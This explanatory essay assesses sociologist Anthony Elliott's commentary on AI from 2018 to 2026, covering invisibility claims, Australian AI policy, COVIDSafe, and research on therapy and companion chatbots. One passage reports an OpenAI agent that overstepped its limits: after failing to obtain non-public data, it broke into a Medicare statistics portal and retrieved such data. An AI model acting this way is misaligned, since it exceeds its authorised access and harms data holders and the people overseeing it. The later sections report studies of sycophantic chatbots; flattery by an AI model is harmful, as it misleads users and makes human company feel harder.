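# Anthony Elliott's public commentary on artificial intelligence, 2018 to 2026

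## Who Anthony Elliott is, and his early message that AI is already here (2018–2019)

Anthony Elliott is an Australian sociologist who writes about personal identity and, since about 2018, about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people's lives. He studied politics and sociology at the University of Melbourne and then took a doctorate at Cambridge, supervised by Anthony Giddens, one of Britain's best-known sociologists. He was professor of sociology at the University of Kent from 2004 to 2006 and headed the sociology department at Flinders University, in Adelaide, until 2012. He then spent more than a decade at the University of South Australia, first as director of its Hawke Research Institute and later as head of a centre on digital change named after the European Union's Jean Monnet programme. His Adelaide University staff profile, *Anthony Elliott*, lists him as the centre's executive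 director and as Bradley Distinguished Professor of Sociology. Adelaide University was formed when the University of South Australia merged with the University of Adelaide, and his job there is largely the same as before. He has written or edited about fifty books.

Elliott turned to AI late in his career. Thesis Eleven's *Book Review* (2023) lists psychoanalytic theory, individualism, social mobility and globalisation among his main subjects, with the future of work, care of the elderly and self-driving cars as recent additions. Giddens had argued that people in modern societies keep revising how they live as new information reaches them, a habit that sociologists call reflexivity, and Elliott has applied the idea to AI. He told the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2024), a series run by American philosophers, that his work on the digital revolution connects with a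 much older project of developing an account of the human agent that social scientists could use. He therefore asks what AI does to people and leaves the engineering to others. In *Anthony Elliott. The Culture of AI* (2020), a review of Elliott's first book on the subject, McLay called it "very much a book about people, not robots". Elliott claims no technical skill, and said in Seriously Social's *Menace or saviour?*, a 2020 podcast episode, that his children often tell him he is not very good at the digital revolution. He does have a policy credential, having sat on the expert working group for the 2019 ACOLA report, a study of AI by the Australian Council of Learned Academies.

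Four technical terms recur in his talks and articles. An algorithm is a set of steps that a computer follows to turn an input into a result; a phone uses one to put contacts in alphabetical order. Machine learning means building software that finds patterns in data, without a programmer writing every rule. Many spam filters work this way. People mark messages as junk, the software works out which words, links and senders are more common in junk than in ordinary mail, and it scores each new message by its resemblance to the junk. A predictive algorithm is software that estimates what a person will want or do next, usually using machine learning. An online shop, for example, can find people who bought similar things to a customer and show that customer what else they bought. A general-purpose technology is one that serves as the base for many others. Electricity is the standard example, since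 refrigerators, lifts and telephones all depend on it.

### The 2018 lecture and the interviews that followed

Elliott set out his early message in a public lecture at Western Sydney University titled "AI is not what you think: Everyday Life and the Digital Revolution". The lecture was almost certainly on Thursday, 13 September 2018, the date given in an early event notice, the University of South Australia's *Social Sciences Week* (2018). In a later press release, dated 6 September, the University of South Australia (2018) announced the lecture for "Thursday, September 16", but 16 September was a Sunday. The lecture was part of Australia's first Social Sciences Week, which ran from 10 to 16 September, and the press release probably gave the week's closing date by mistake.

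The lecture survives only as an abstract and as quotations in the press release. According to the abstract, much conventional wisdom about AI is "either ill-considered or plain wrong", because people think of the AI revolution as still to come when it is already well under way. Its examples range from industrial robots and military drones to chatbots. "This is not future forecasting, our lives are already saturated with AI," Elliott said in the press release, citing the everyday examples of Google Maps, Uber, Amazon's recommendations, spam filters, "robo-readers" (programs that grade essays) and the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. He also made a comparison that he has used ever since: "Just like electricity, AI is largely invisible and will soon be ubiquitous." He meant that it works behind the scenes, opening airport doors, guiding cars through unknown streets and answering customers who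 believe that a person is on the other end.

He also expected AI to destroy some jobs, improve others and create new ones, which was a common view at the time. His more distinctive point was that AI was "blurring the lines" of human communication. This theme became more prominent when he gave the lecture at the London School of Economics on 2 May 2019, with Giddens and Judy Wajcman, a sociologist of technology, as respondents. The abstract published by the University of South Australia (2019), which is again all that is available, now focuses on conversation between people and machines.

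Two radio interviews from these years provide even less evidence. The Sydney station 2SER has a short, undated summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, which is probably from 2019, since it promotes *The Culture of AI* and refers to 2020 as in the future. Its opening contrast between future super-robots and changes in the "here-and-now" closely follows the University of South Australia's (2019) announcement of the book that March. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, interviewed him on 27 November 2019, according to the date on its page *Anthony Elliott* (2019). The page has about twenty minutes of audio and a one-sentence description, which is almost word for word the publicity text in *Adrift in today's sea of AI*, Taylor & Francis' notice for the same book. The written summaries are therefore not good evidence of what Elliott said on air, but they do show how consistently he and his publicists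 put the message.

The publisher's notice also includes praise from Giddens, who commended Elliott for analysing the "here and now" instead of offering "an exercise in futurology". His praise carries less weight than McLay's review because he was Elliott's supervisor. McLay agreed that AI was already shaping daily life and valued the book as a wake-up call to sociologists, but observed that Elliott "makes few claims regarding the nature of these transformations" and thought experienced researchers might get less from its substance.

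### Invisible like electricity

Elliott repeated the claim for years with small changes of wording. In May 2020, on an episode of the Seriously Social podcast about the pandemic, he called AI a general-purpose technology and said that "no one's ever actually clapped eyes on a smart algorithm". He added that people know AI by its effects, much as they know God or globalisation. In November 2024 he gave the Blog of the APA nearly the same list of examples as in 2018, in the same order, and then said, "Like electricity, AI is essentially invisible." Where he had earlier said that AI "will soon be ubiquitous", he now said it had "fast become" a general-purpose technology, and "largely" invisible had become "essentially" invisible. He made this stronger claim two years after ChatGPT came out, just as AI was becoming much easier to notice.

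The comparison with electricity works well for spam filters and shopping recommendations. People tend to notice a spam filter only when a real message goes missing, much as they notice the grid during a power cut. Other items on his list fit badly. An ordinary automatic door opens because a motion sensor trips a switch, with no learning involved, so that example makes sense only if he meant the airport gates that match a traveller's face to a passport. Siri and Alexa are harder to overlook than electricity because they have names and voices, and people speak to them aloud. The 2018 press release begins by describing Siri as a lost driver's best friend, then says it drives him crazy by failing to find a phone number.

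The exceptions have since become the main case. More than a billion people now use AI, many of them through chatbots, where they know a machine is answering. Nickels (2026), in *Knowing when and when not to use AI*, reported that an Australian community panel of 25 people aged 19 to 68 found AI increasingly difficult to avoid. The panel is too small to represent the country, but people who find AI hard to avoid have clearly noticed it. On this evidence, Elliott was right that AI would be everywhere but wrong that it would go unseen. The panel members also thought it more important to be able to question AI and decide when to use it than to know how it works, which is close to Elliott's own order of priorities.

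His remark about never seeing an algorithm does offer him a defence. Someone who switches on a lamp knows that it runs on electricity but cannot see the current, just as someone who chats with a bot knows that it is a machine but cannot see the calculations or data behind its reply. In that sense AI is as invisible in 2026 as it was in 2018. But Elliott usually made the stronger claim that people were often dealing with AI without realising it, and that claim has dated. The comparison with electricity also hides a difference that matters for his later work. Every house on a street gets the same current, but a recommendation system gives each customer different results and adjusts them to what the customer does next.

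A technology can be in use before it changes how people live. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, also likens AI to electricity in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor and discussed on the podcast Poets & Thinkers. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more cautious lesson from the history than Elliott does, because factories needed decades to reorganise around electric power. Elliott's list of products proves that AI had arrived by 2018, but he would have needed evidence about how people lived before and after to prove the claim in the lecture's abstract that AI was already "transforming all aspects of our lives".

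Elliott's least developed claim is that the revolution is unfolding in "complex and uneven ways across the globe". He repeats the phrase from the 2018 abstract to the 2024 interview, mostly without saying which countries or groups are ahead, or why. He comes closest to explaining this when he compares national contact-tracing apps during the pandemic.

### More conversations with robots than with a partner

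The 2SER summary includes a forecast that by 2020 the average person would have more conversations with robots than with their partner. The station gave no source, but in a January 2019 article for The Conversation, *Will talking to AI voice assistants re-engineer our human conversations?*, Elliott had credited the forecast to Gartner, a firm that advises companies on information technology.

The forecast goes back to Gartner's annual symposium in Orlando in October 2016. A news agency report, TechCentral.ie's *By 2020, you'll talk more to machines than a spouse*, quotes it as "the average person will have more conversations with bots than with their spouse". The line is not in the official list of ten predictions that Gartner (2016) issued during the event. The nearest item there is that by 2020 people would do 30 percent of their web browsing sessions without a screen. The remark about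 spouses seems to have been a presenter's way of making that prediction vivid, and it spread much more widely than the original. Jenny Beresford repeated it in CIO New Zealand's *Bots, AR and digital giants*, with "within three years" as the deadline. By the time it reached Elliott's readers, "bots" had become "robots" and the spouse a partner. The change to "robots" matters because a bot can be a few lines of text on an airline's website.

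The prediction that the average person would talk more with machines than with a spouse by 2020 almost certainly did not come true. Nobody seems to have counted the conversations, and Gartner never said what would qualify as one, so this judgement rests on how few people used the technology. In a survey of 3,021 consumers in late 2016, Gartner (2016) found that 42 percent of American respondents and 32 percent of British ones had used a voice assistant on their phone in the previous three months. In 2018, fewer than 4 percent of organisations had deployed chatbots or similar tools (Gartner, 2018). In the autumn of 2019 Cowan, in *Voice assistant technology is in danger of trying to be too human*, cited an estimate that just over 200 million homes had a smart speaker, about a tenth of the world's households. Use would have had to multiply within months for the prediction to come true.

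Elliott could be sceptical of such predictions. The British author David Levy had predicted that marriages between humans and robots would be commonplace by 2050. Elliott judged this "unlikely" in his book *The Culture of AI*, according to University College Dublin's piece of the same name (2020). He repeated Gartner's forecast without any such comment.

He was no more careful with a statistic he used alongside it. The 2018 press release attributed more than 60 percent of internet traffic to machine-to-machine communication, which he described as conversation by "chatbots and softbots". In the article for The Conversation, the same 60 percent also covers person-to-machine communication. On the 2SER page, it covers machine-to-machine and "person to person" communication, which would leave very little out. Elliott did not say in either text who had produced the figure. Internet traffic is in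 any case a poor measure of conversation, because it counts data, and one large software update can move more data than a year of requests to Alexa.

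## His case for a national AI policy, and AI in the pandemic (2019–2020)

ACOLA launched its report on AI in Canberra on 30 July 2019. Elliott had spent nine months on the seven-member working group that, according to ACOLA (2019), was responsible for the report and its key findings. On the same day The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, published his own article about the report, *How Australia can make AI work for our economy*. In it, Elliott turned from describing AI to asking what the country should do about it. According to a note at the end, the views are his and not ACOLA's. His views differ from ACOLA's in places.

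Elliott began by complaining that Australia had been "relatively late" to face the challenges of AI, compared with the European Union, Japan, the United States and Britain. He explained in a University of South Australia press release (2019) that most advanced countries had already completed government-sponsored reviews. He named the House of Lords committee on AI, which had reported in April 2018, as the benchmark. The complaint was fair, and InnovationAus' *AI roadmap points to co-creation* carried the same view a few months later. But the date of a review is a poor guide to how well a country later governs AI. The Australian government was also already consulting on an ethics framework, and ACOLA had sent it a submission in May.

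He next argued that AI differs from earlier automation because machines are now "mobile, situationally aware, adaptive" and in constant communication with one another. A warehouse robot that steers around people fits this description, but software that completes tax returns, one of his examples in the press release, does not move and has no surroundings to be aware of. In the more careful ACOLA report, *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence*, Walsh, Levy and colleagues (2019) thought it might be too early to say whether AI would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution had, though they were sure that it was moving faster. They confined themselves to "narrow" systems built for particular problems. They expected software that matched the full range of human abilities to take decades or even centuries, if anyone managed it at all. To illustrate the limits,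 they noted that AlphaZero, a program that had learnt chess and Go, could not translate English into Mandarin or read X-rays, both of which chatbots now do.

Elliott wrote that one of the group's big challenges had been to distinguish between "euphoric and cataclysmic visions of AI". Walsh and colleagues explained that neither extreme helps because both distract from the technology's wide-ranging and less obvious effects. That is sensible advice for a government department, but it does not show that either vision is false, and Elliott did not estimate how likely they were. He had also opened his article with a fairly euphoric forecast that AI would add US$16 trillion to the world economy.

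He wanted policy to balance innovation, such as new industry and infrastructure, against risks such as unemployment and autonomous weapons. Few people would object to this, but it would give little guidance to a minister deciding whether to allow a profitable but risky product. His own position is unclear. In the article he wanted Australia to be "much more agile and prepared to change fast", which a technology company would welcome. In a nearly identical passage in the press release, he wanted it to be "much more interventionist", which would worry the same company.

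He was more specific about education. As machines took over routine tasks, he expected employers to want people with interpersonal skills and critical thinking. He called for AI training in schools, vocational colleges and universities, with short courses to certify digital literacy, the knowledge people need to use and judge digital technology. Walsh and colleagues said this should cover what AI can and cannot do, how it uses data, and which of its risks are realistic. They also wanted education to develop "emotional literacy", a phrase Elliott later adopted.

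### The ACOLA framework and the summit

The ACOLA group proposed a national framework with five main actions:

- education to help the public understand AI
- advice on buying AI systems, especially for public bodies and smaller firms
- stronger regulation, through existing regulators and institutions
- design requirements that draw on several disciplines, so that AI has good social effects
- investment in AI research and skills.

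An independent body, either new or an existing one with a wider remit, would lead this work. The group compared it with the Australian Communications and Media Authority, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications. They thought existing rules on human rights, privacy and data security could cover much of AI, and advised changing them "only where necessary". But they identified gaps, including automated decisions that organisations make about people without disclosing it.

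In his article, Elliott leaves out the independent body and calls instead for a national summit, which he thought was "urgently needed." Politicians, policymakers, business and industry leaders, and members of the wider community would work there towards a common ethical framework. Walsh and colleagues had already mentioned a summit as one example of how to start a national discussion, but Elliott added the urgency. A summit is also easier to arrange than an independent body, because a government can hold one in a day, while an independent body needs staff, a budget and probably legislation.

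### The US$16 trillion and the word "unsupervised"

Elliott wrote that, by "some estimates" of growth from higher productivity, AI "will contribute approximately $US16 trillion" to the world economy by 2030. His link leads to *The global economy will be $16 trillion bigger by 2030* (Chainey, 2017), a World Economic Forum article about a single estimate by PwC, which advises companies on AI among other things. PwC had calculated that AI could make the world economy up to 14 percent, or US$15.7 trillion, larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be. Elliott therefore presented one estimate as several and treated its upper limit as the expected result. He also wrongly attributed the whole sum to productivity. fDi Intelligence's *PwC AI is a global economy game changer* gives PwC's breakdown as about US$6.6 trillion from higher productivity and US$9 trillion from consumer demand. The ACOLA report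 quotes PwC directly, including the words "could" and "up to".

Later estimates vary widely. Our Today's *AI adoption could reshape boost global GDP* reports that newer PwC research put the gain at up to 15 percentage points by 2035, 8 percent if trust and cooperation are lower, and only 1 percent in its pessimistic scenario. The Australian minister Andrew Charlton has since cited a range of US$4 trillion to US$15 trillion over the next decade. Nobody will be able to check the original figure directly, even in 2030, because it compares the real economy with a hypothetical one without AI.

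The article also describes machine learning as "smart algorithms that improve their performance unsupervised", often by sorting and classifying large sets of data. Elliott probably meant that nobody directs the software at each step, but "unsupervised" has a narrower meaning in computer science. In supervised learning, the software trains on examples labelled with the right answer, such as thousands of scans that doctors have marked as showing a tumour or not. It adjusts until its answers match the doctors', and then it classifies new scans. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the software looks for patterns, for instance by grouping shoppers with similar habits.

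Classifying is the standard task of supervised learning, and medical diagnosis, one of Elliott's three examples, usually depends on it. The ACOLA report doesn't help much here, because it describes unsupervised learning as "self-improvement" and supervised learning as teaching by a developer. The distinction matters for policy because the answers that supervised software learns from usually come from people. If doctors have missed a disease more often in women, software that learns from their records can repeat the error, and a reader who thinks the machine taught itself will not know where to look for the cause.

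### What he said about the pandemic

In May 2020 Elliott discussed AI and COVID-19 on the Seriously Social podcast. The host, Ginger Gorman, recalled that the historian Frank Bongiorno had stressed the similarities with the influenza pandemic of 1918–19. Elliott disagreed. He called today's societies "high reflexivity societies", in which people learn almost at once what the virus is doing and how other countries are responding, and change their behaviour accordingly. In 1918, he argued, information spread more slowly and behaviour changed more slowly too.

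The difference is real, but Elliott overstated it. Australia began quarantining ships in October 1918 after telegraphed reports of outbreaks in New Zealand and South Africa, months before the disease spread within the country. And his main example of fast information, the contact-tracing app, turned out to provide very little that was useful.

Australia's app, COVIDSafe, used Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to record which other users had been nearby. A user who tested positive could upload the record to a central store, and health officials then contacted anyone who had been close for long enough to catch the virus. This required no machine learning, although the episode was about AI. Elliott compared COVIDSafe with Singapore's similar app and with China's, which was compulsory, was linked to a person's identity number and used colour codes to decide where people could go. He also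 pointed to a planned European system, PEPP-PT, which he hoped would let people travel easily between countries. PEPP-PT achieved little, and Germany had already turned to a different design in late April. Elliott did not explain why countries took different approaches.

Elliott was partly sympathetic to privacy concerns about the app. When Gorman told him that the economist Richard Holden had suggested that people who refused to download it were selfish, Elliott did not agree. He said he could see why people were worried, because the federal government held the data centrally and might use it for other purposes. He linked this to commercial tracking by Facebook, Google and payment apps, and to Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, in which she argues that companies profit by predicting what people will do and selling the predictions. He also found it "really disturbing"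 that governments, especially in India and China, were using AI to monitor social media. But he thought people had to weigh all this against a "very menacing" virus.

The fear of misuse does not seem to have come true in Australia. The Department of Health's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023) states that the app's strong privacy controls stayed in place throughout, and the national privacy regulator assessed it five times. The fear proved justified in Singapore, where the government acknowledged in January 2021 that police could obtain data from its app for criminal investigations.

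### How COVIDSafe performed

Elliott noted that more than 4.5 million people had downloaded COVIDSafe within days, but said that "the jury's out" on its effect. The app performed poorly in a study of all 619 cases among people over 12 in New South Wales between May and November 2020. *The COVIDSafe app was designed to help contact tracers*, the University of Queensland's summary of the study, reports that only 22 percent of the infected people were using the app. It detected 15 percent of the close contacts that contact tracers found by ordinary means, and 61 percent of the people it flagged as close contacts were not linked to a case. It found only 17 contacts that the tracers had missed. *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness*, which covers such apps across the Western Pacific, reports that those 17 made up 0.07 percent of all close contacts recorded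 in the period.

The consultancy Abt Associates evaluated the app for the Department of Health and reached a similar conclusion. McDonald (2021) reported in *Independent COVIDSafe app evaluation finds it ineffective and inefficient* that the app had found no new contacts in Victoria or Queensland by November 2020 and had made more work for public health staff.

According to Information Age's *10m COVIDSafe app pings just 779 cases*, the government argued in its first official report, which covered the period to May 2021, that officials rarely needed the app because Australia had controlled the virus so well, and that it had designed the app for larger outbreaks. Larger outbreaks soon came with the Delta and Omicron variants, but the app did no better. The government reported 2,827 potential close contacts in the first report and 2,829 in the final one, so COVIDSafe identified two more in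 its last fifteen months. By then the states were relying on compulsory QR-code check-ins at shops and restaurants, a technology that Elliott had associated with China.

Contact-tracing apps could work better than this. In *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021) analysed data from Norway's first app and estimated that manual tracing could not have identified at least 11 percent of the close contacts the app found. But Norway suspended the app in June 2020 after the country's data protection authority objected to how much information it collected.

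### Supercomputers and drones

Elliott was more hopeful about supercomputers. IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NASA and others were sharing computing power with scientists, including access to Summit, then the world's most powerful supercomputer. He said researchers had used Summit to narrow billions of molecules to millions of possible treatments in a week, work that used to take six months. Such screening speeds up only the first step, because doctors still have to test promising molecules on patients. In June 2020, a large trial in British hospitals showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid in use for decades, reduced COVID deaths. It was the first drug shown to do so. Elliott did warn that technology would not "automatically" solve the problem.

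He was less cautious about a drone that his own university was developing with a Canadian company. It would fly over crowds, measure people's temperature and breathing, and detect coughs and sneezes. He called it a "novel" way to tackle the virus and did not mention privacy, though minutes earlier he had sympathised with people who distrusted COVIDSafe. People in a crowd cannot opt out of a drone overhead the way Australians could choose not to install the app. The company, Draganfly, had announced a trial with the police in Westport, Connecticut, in April 2020, but the town withdrew within days after residents complained about surveillance. Draganfly later offered the technology for health-screening stations on the ground, where people at least know that a machine is checking them.

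### Australian AI policy since 2019

Australia held a national AI summit three and a half months after Elliott called for one. The industry minister, Karen Andrews, opened the summit, called Techtonic, at Old Parliament House in Canberra on 15 November 2019. There is no sign that she was responding to him, and the summit only partly matched his proposal. InnovationAus reported more than 100 participants from universities and industry, whereas Elliott had also asked for people from the broader community. In *Opening keynote at Techtonic*, Andrews told the audience that they had "all embraced AI" and that the challenge was to get other Australians to do the same. She also promised that AI would create jobs, "not destroy them", which is closer to the euphoric vision than to the balance Elliott recommended. The speakers listed in the Committee for Melbourne's *A Federal Government Roadmap for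 Artificial Intelligence* (2019) include Genevieve Bell, another member of the ACOLA working group, but not Elliott.

The government did produce an ethical framework, which Andrews had launched the week before. Its eight principles, which include fairness, transparency and accountability, are voluntary. A second summit took place in 2021, but the government introduced no binding rules. In September 2024 it proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, then set them aside in its National AI Plan of December 2025 and relied mainly on existing laws. The Australian Government (2026) kept to that approach in its March response to a Senate inquiry, alongside a new AI Safety Institute. In July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised laws on creative copyright and on AI data centres' use of power and water, as The Jakarta Post's *Australian PM says to enact laws to govern AI* (2026) reported.

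Elliott's complaint about lateness is therefore stronger now than when he made it, especially since the European Union passed a general AI law in 2024. But he shares some responsibility for the approach, because he co-wrote a report that advised governments to use existing laws wherever they could. Even the legal gaps that the report identified took years to close. According to the OAIC, the national privacy regulator, the requirement for privacy policies to disclose the use of personal information in automated decisions that may significantly affect people begins only on 10 December 2026.

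An incident in June 2026 did more to change the government's mind than any summit. An internal OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed an address for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office learnt of the breach nine days later.

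On 10 November Albanese announced a dedicated AI regulator. Companies that develop the most advanced models would have to allow independent evaluations, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly, or face "significant penalties", according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, including one to consider criminal law reform, possibly with an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) noted that Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law.

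The regulator would closely resemble the independent body that the ACOLA group proposed in 2019, but it would focus mainly on the security of advanced models, which the group did not consider. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would test the models. The Australian Computer Society has asked where the people qualified to do that work will come from.

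## Chatbots, dating apps and personal relationships (2022–2023)

After the pandemic, Elliott shifted his commentary from national policy to private life. His book *Algorithmic Intimacy* came out in October 2022, and he discussed the subject on 24 May 2023 on Thinking Allowed, a BBC Radio 4 programme about social science presented by the sociologist Laurie Taylor. According to the summary of the episode, *Digital intimacy*, the book suggests that machine intelligence is changing human bonds, "from sexual partners to friendship and therapy". The producers wrote the summary, which doesn't quote Elliott, so the book and its reviews are a better guide to his argument.

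The other guest, Carolina Bandinelli of the University of Warwick, had studied Tinder and other dating apps and found that sex and love were not central to how people used them. Her finding complicates Elliott's argument, because if many people open Tinder mainly to pass the time, the app learns what keeps them swiping, and they are hardly relying on it to choose a partner.

Elliott does not seem to have written an article or given an interview about ChatGPT in 2022 or 2023, although it came out seven weeks after his book. Most of the chatbots he had in mind were therefore older and more limited.

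### How algorithmic intimacy works

Elliott uses the term "algorithmic intimacy" for personal relationships shaped by predictive algorithms. An app records what a person likes, predicts what they will want next, and offers it. If the offers are good, the person comes to rely on them and puts less effort into dealing with other people.

Dariusz Brzeziński, who reviewed the book for Thesis Eleven, drew four features from it: technology engineers the closeness, users do not know how the algorithms work, conversation is superficial because it rests on probabilities, and people can keep many relationships going at once. The third point does not follow, because a program that calculates probabilities can still produce a thoughtful reply, as current chatbots often do.

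A dating app records which profiles a user accepts and rejects, and each swipe helps it choose the next one. It can show a woman the men liked by women with similar tastes, much as an online shop uses purchases to recommend products. She no longer has to approach strangers or ask friends for introductions, and on Tinder she seldom learns who turned her down, because only people who have liked each other can talk. In a review for Science & Technology Studies, Trauttmansdorff explained that for Elliott such apps offer an ideal relationship that people can easily consume, without hard decisions or responsibility for choosing a partner. In a passage quoted by Yao (2024) in the International Journal of Communication, Elliott wrote of "the elimination of unpredictability, uncertainty and ambivalence".

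This describes the search for a partner better than it describes what follows. A first date with a stranger from an app is at least as unpredictable as one with a friend of a friend. The app makes it easier to find people, but its user may then have to deal with more of them than before.

Elliott's argument is stronger for a therapy chatbot, because the program takes the other person's place. Suppose a user types that he has had a bad week and that nobody likes him. The program classifies the message as a sign of low mood and offers an exercise, such as listing the evidence for and against the thought. The exercise comes from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which treats depression and anxiety by changing habits of thought and behaviour. The program can record whether his mood improves and use that to choose the next exercise. He can use it at any hour, as often as he likes. After a few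 weeks he may open the app when he would once have rung a friend, who might have disagreed with him or wanted to talk about her own week.

Elliott thought these programs were too cheerful and too focused on the present to help people reflect on painful emotions and their past. Trauttmansdorff quotes his phrase for this, "pathological optimism", and applies it to many other products, including companion chatbots that are always available and affirming. Part of the complaint is about CBT, since human therapists who practise it also concentrate on present habits. A sociologist with Elliott's background in psychoanalytic theory might well find them shallow too. Elliott also objected that therapy apps handle social problems as if they were personal ones, which applies to any treatment of individuals.

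In the book's preface, he attributed the threat to relationships to the way people organise their lives around automated systems, not to "the digital revolution as such". The publisher's description adds the word "unthinkingly", so someone who meets people through an app and then makes up her own mind should be safe. This qualification is sensible, but it makes the claim harder to test. Without a way to recognise unthinking use other than by its bad results, anyone who comes to no harm can be counted as thoughtful. The same description refers to "a growing emergency in personal agency and human bonds", which would require unthinking use to be common.

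### The reviews

Reviewers mostly admired the book. Bishop, in her Australian Book Review piece *Intimate bonds*, called it an "urgently needed framework". She began with a 2021 paper in which scientists at Woebot Health claimed that people could form human-level bonds with the company's therapy chatbot, Woebot. Bishop took this to mean that the part of therapy that might have seemed most human could be automated and sold to millions of people at once.

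Yao and Brzeziński praised Elliott for avoiding a dystopian account. Yao, who had almost no objections, quoted his description of his own approach as "full of even-handedness", which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

Trauttmansdorff thought the book a very important introduction but was more critical. He wanted more detail about the cases, the people who design and repair these systems, and the different kinds of people who use them. He also asked about the many failures and errors users run into. That question matters most because Elliott's argument holds only if predictions are good enough for people to rely on, and a user whose dating app keeps suggesting unsuitable men has good reason to think for herself.

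The book offers a partial answer about users. Its last chapter distinguishes three versions of algorithmic intimacy: conventional, based on rules; cohesive, based on community and cooperation; and individualised, based on self-exploration and invention. Yao also noted the book's many accounts by ordinary people, including a blogger who described using Woebot and a man, Tim Daalderop, who shared screenshots of his conversations with a companion chatbot. But the three versions do not show whether a teenager or a widower is more at risk, and people who publish their chatbot conversations are probably not typical users.

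### Therapy chatbots and depression

Some of Elliott's claims are too broad to test by experiment. He wrote that people were "excluding themselves from their innermost emotions and personal lives", and it is hard to imagine a questionnaire that could establish this. A trial lasting a few weeks also cannot detect a change in a whole society, and the trials described here did not cover dating apps. But researchers can test whether chatbots relieve symptoms, whether people grow attached to them, and whether their users see less of other people.

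The evidence on symptoms is better than Elliott's criticism suggests. In the first randomised trial of Woebot, college students used it for two weeks while a comparison group received only information. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, gives the trial's effect on depression as about 0.44 standard deviations, with no significant difference in anxiety. Later trials had similar results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies with 1,301 participants and found an effect of 0.40 on depression, but almost none on anxiety in eight studies. An effect of 0.40 means the average chatbot user ended up less depressed than about two-thirds of the comparison group.

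*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which pooled trials with adolescents and young adults, found a similar overall benefit for depression. The benefit was clear for chatbots that followed rules or selected stored replies, but the estimate for newer, generative chatbots, which compose their own replies, was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Some studies with disappointing results also appeared to have gone unpublished, though correcting for this barely changed the overall estimate.

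A program can relieve depression and still be shallow in Elliott's sense. But a depressed person who cannot afford a therapist may reasonably prefer a cheerful program to no treatment, even if the program helps only a little.

### Attachment to companion chatbots

In the largest of these trials, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues assigned 2,028 British adults to chat with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They altered the model's internal calculations to make it act warmer and more eager for a relationship with some participants, and colder and more formal with others. People who talked to the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. They also found the model more engaging, but the difference shrank from 11 points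 to 4 over the month. The four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for mental or social health.

This supports Elliott's worry that people can come to depend on something that does little for them. It gives less support to his explanation, which starts with a machine that learns a person's preferences. When Kirk and colleagues gave the model access to a participant's earlier conversations, people found it no more engaging, likeable or helpful. People who discussed emotional topics scored almost 9 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, while a warm model added less than 3 points.

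People do not inevitably become attached to chatbots, either. Guingrich and Graziano, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), asked people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. They found no overall difference in loneliness or in relationships with family and friends. The chatbot users even reported a growing wish to connect with other people over the first two weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that the trial had 183 participants and that, four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. A trial of this size could easily have missed a small effect.

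Heavy users may fare worse. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longest were lonelier at the end, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after allowing for how they had started. But participants chose how long to chat, so feeling worse could have led them to chat more, rather than the reverse. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

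### Less effort with other people

The last step in Elliott's argument, that people put less effort into one another, is the most important and the hardest to study. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing it in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They asked 592 people to discuss a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot, which supported their views, or a neutral one, and then asked what it would be like to discuss it with a friend, partner or relative. People who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (an effect of 0.18 standard deviations) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

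In a longer experiment by the same team, 1,364 people spent three weeks either discussing personal topics with one of three kinds of chatbot or using none. At the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent just as much time with other people. This suggests that a flattering chatbot makes human company seem a little harder and less rewarding, but that people do not give it up, at least within three weeks.

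Over a longer period, chatbot use might reduce the time people spend with each other. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, those who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. This is what Elliott would predict. But the study was not an experiment, and it measured time with people in the same survey as the later chatbot use, so it is impossible to tell which came first. Some users may have turned to chatbots because they had already lost touch with their friends.

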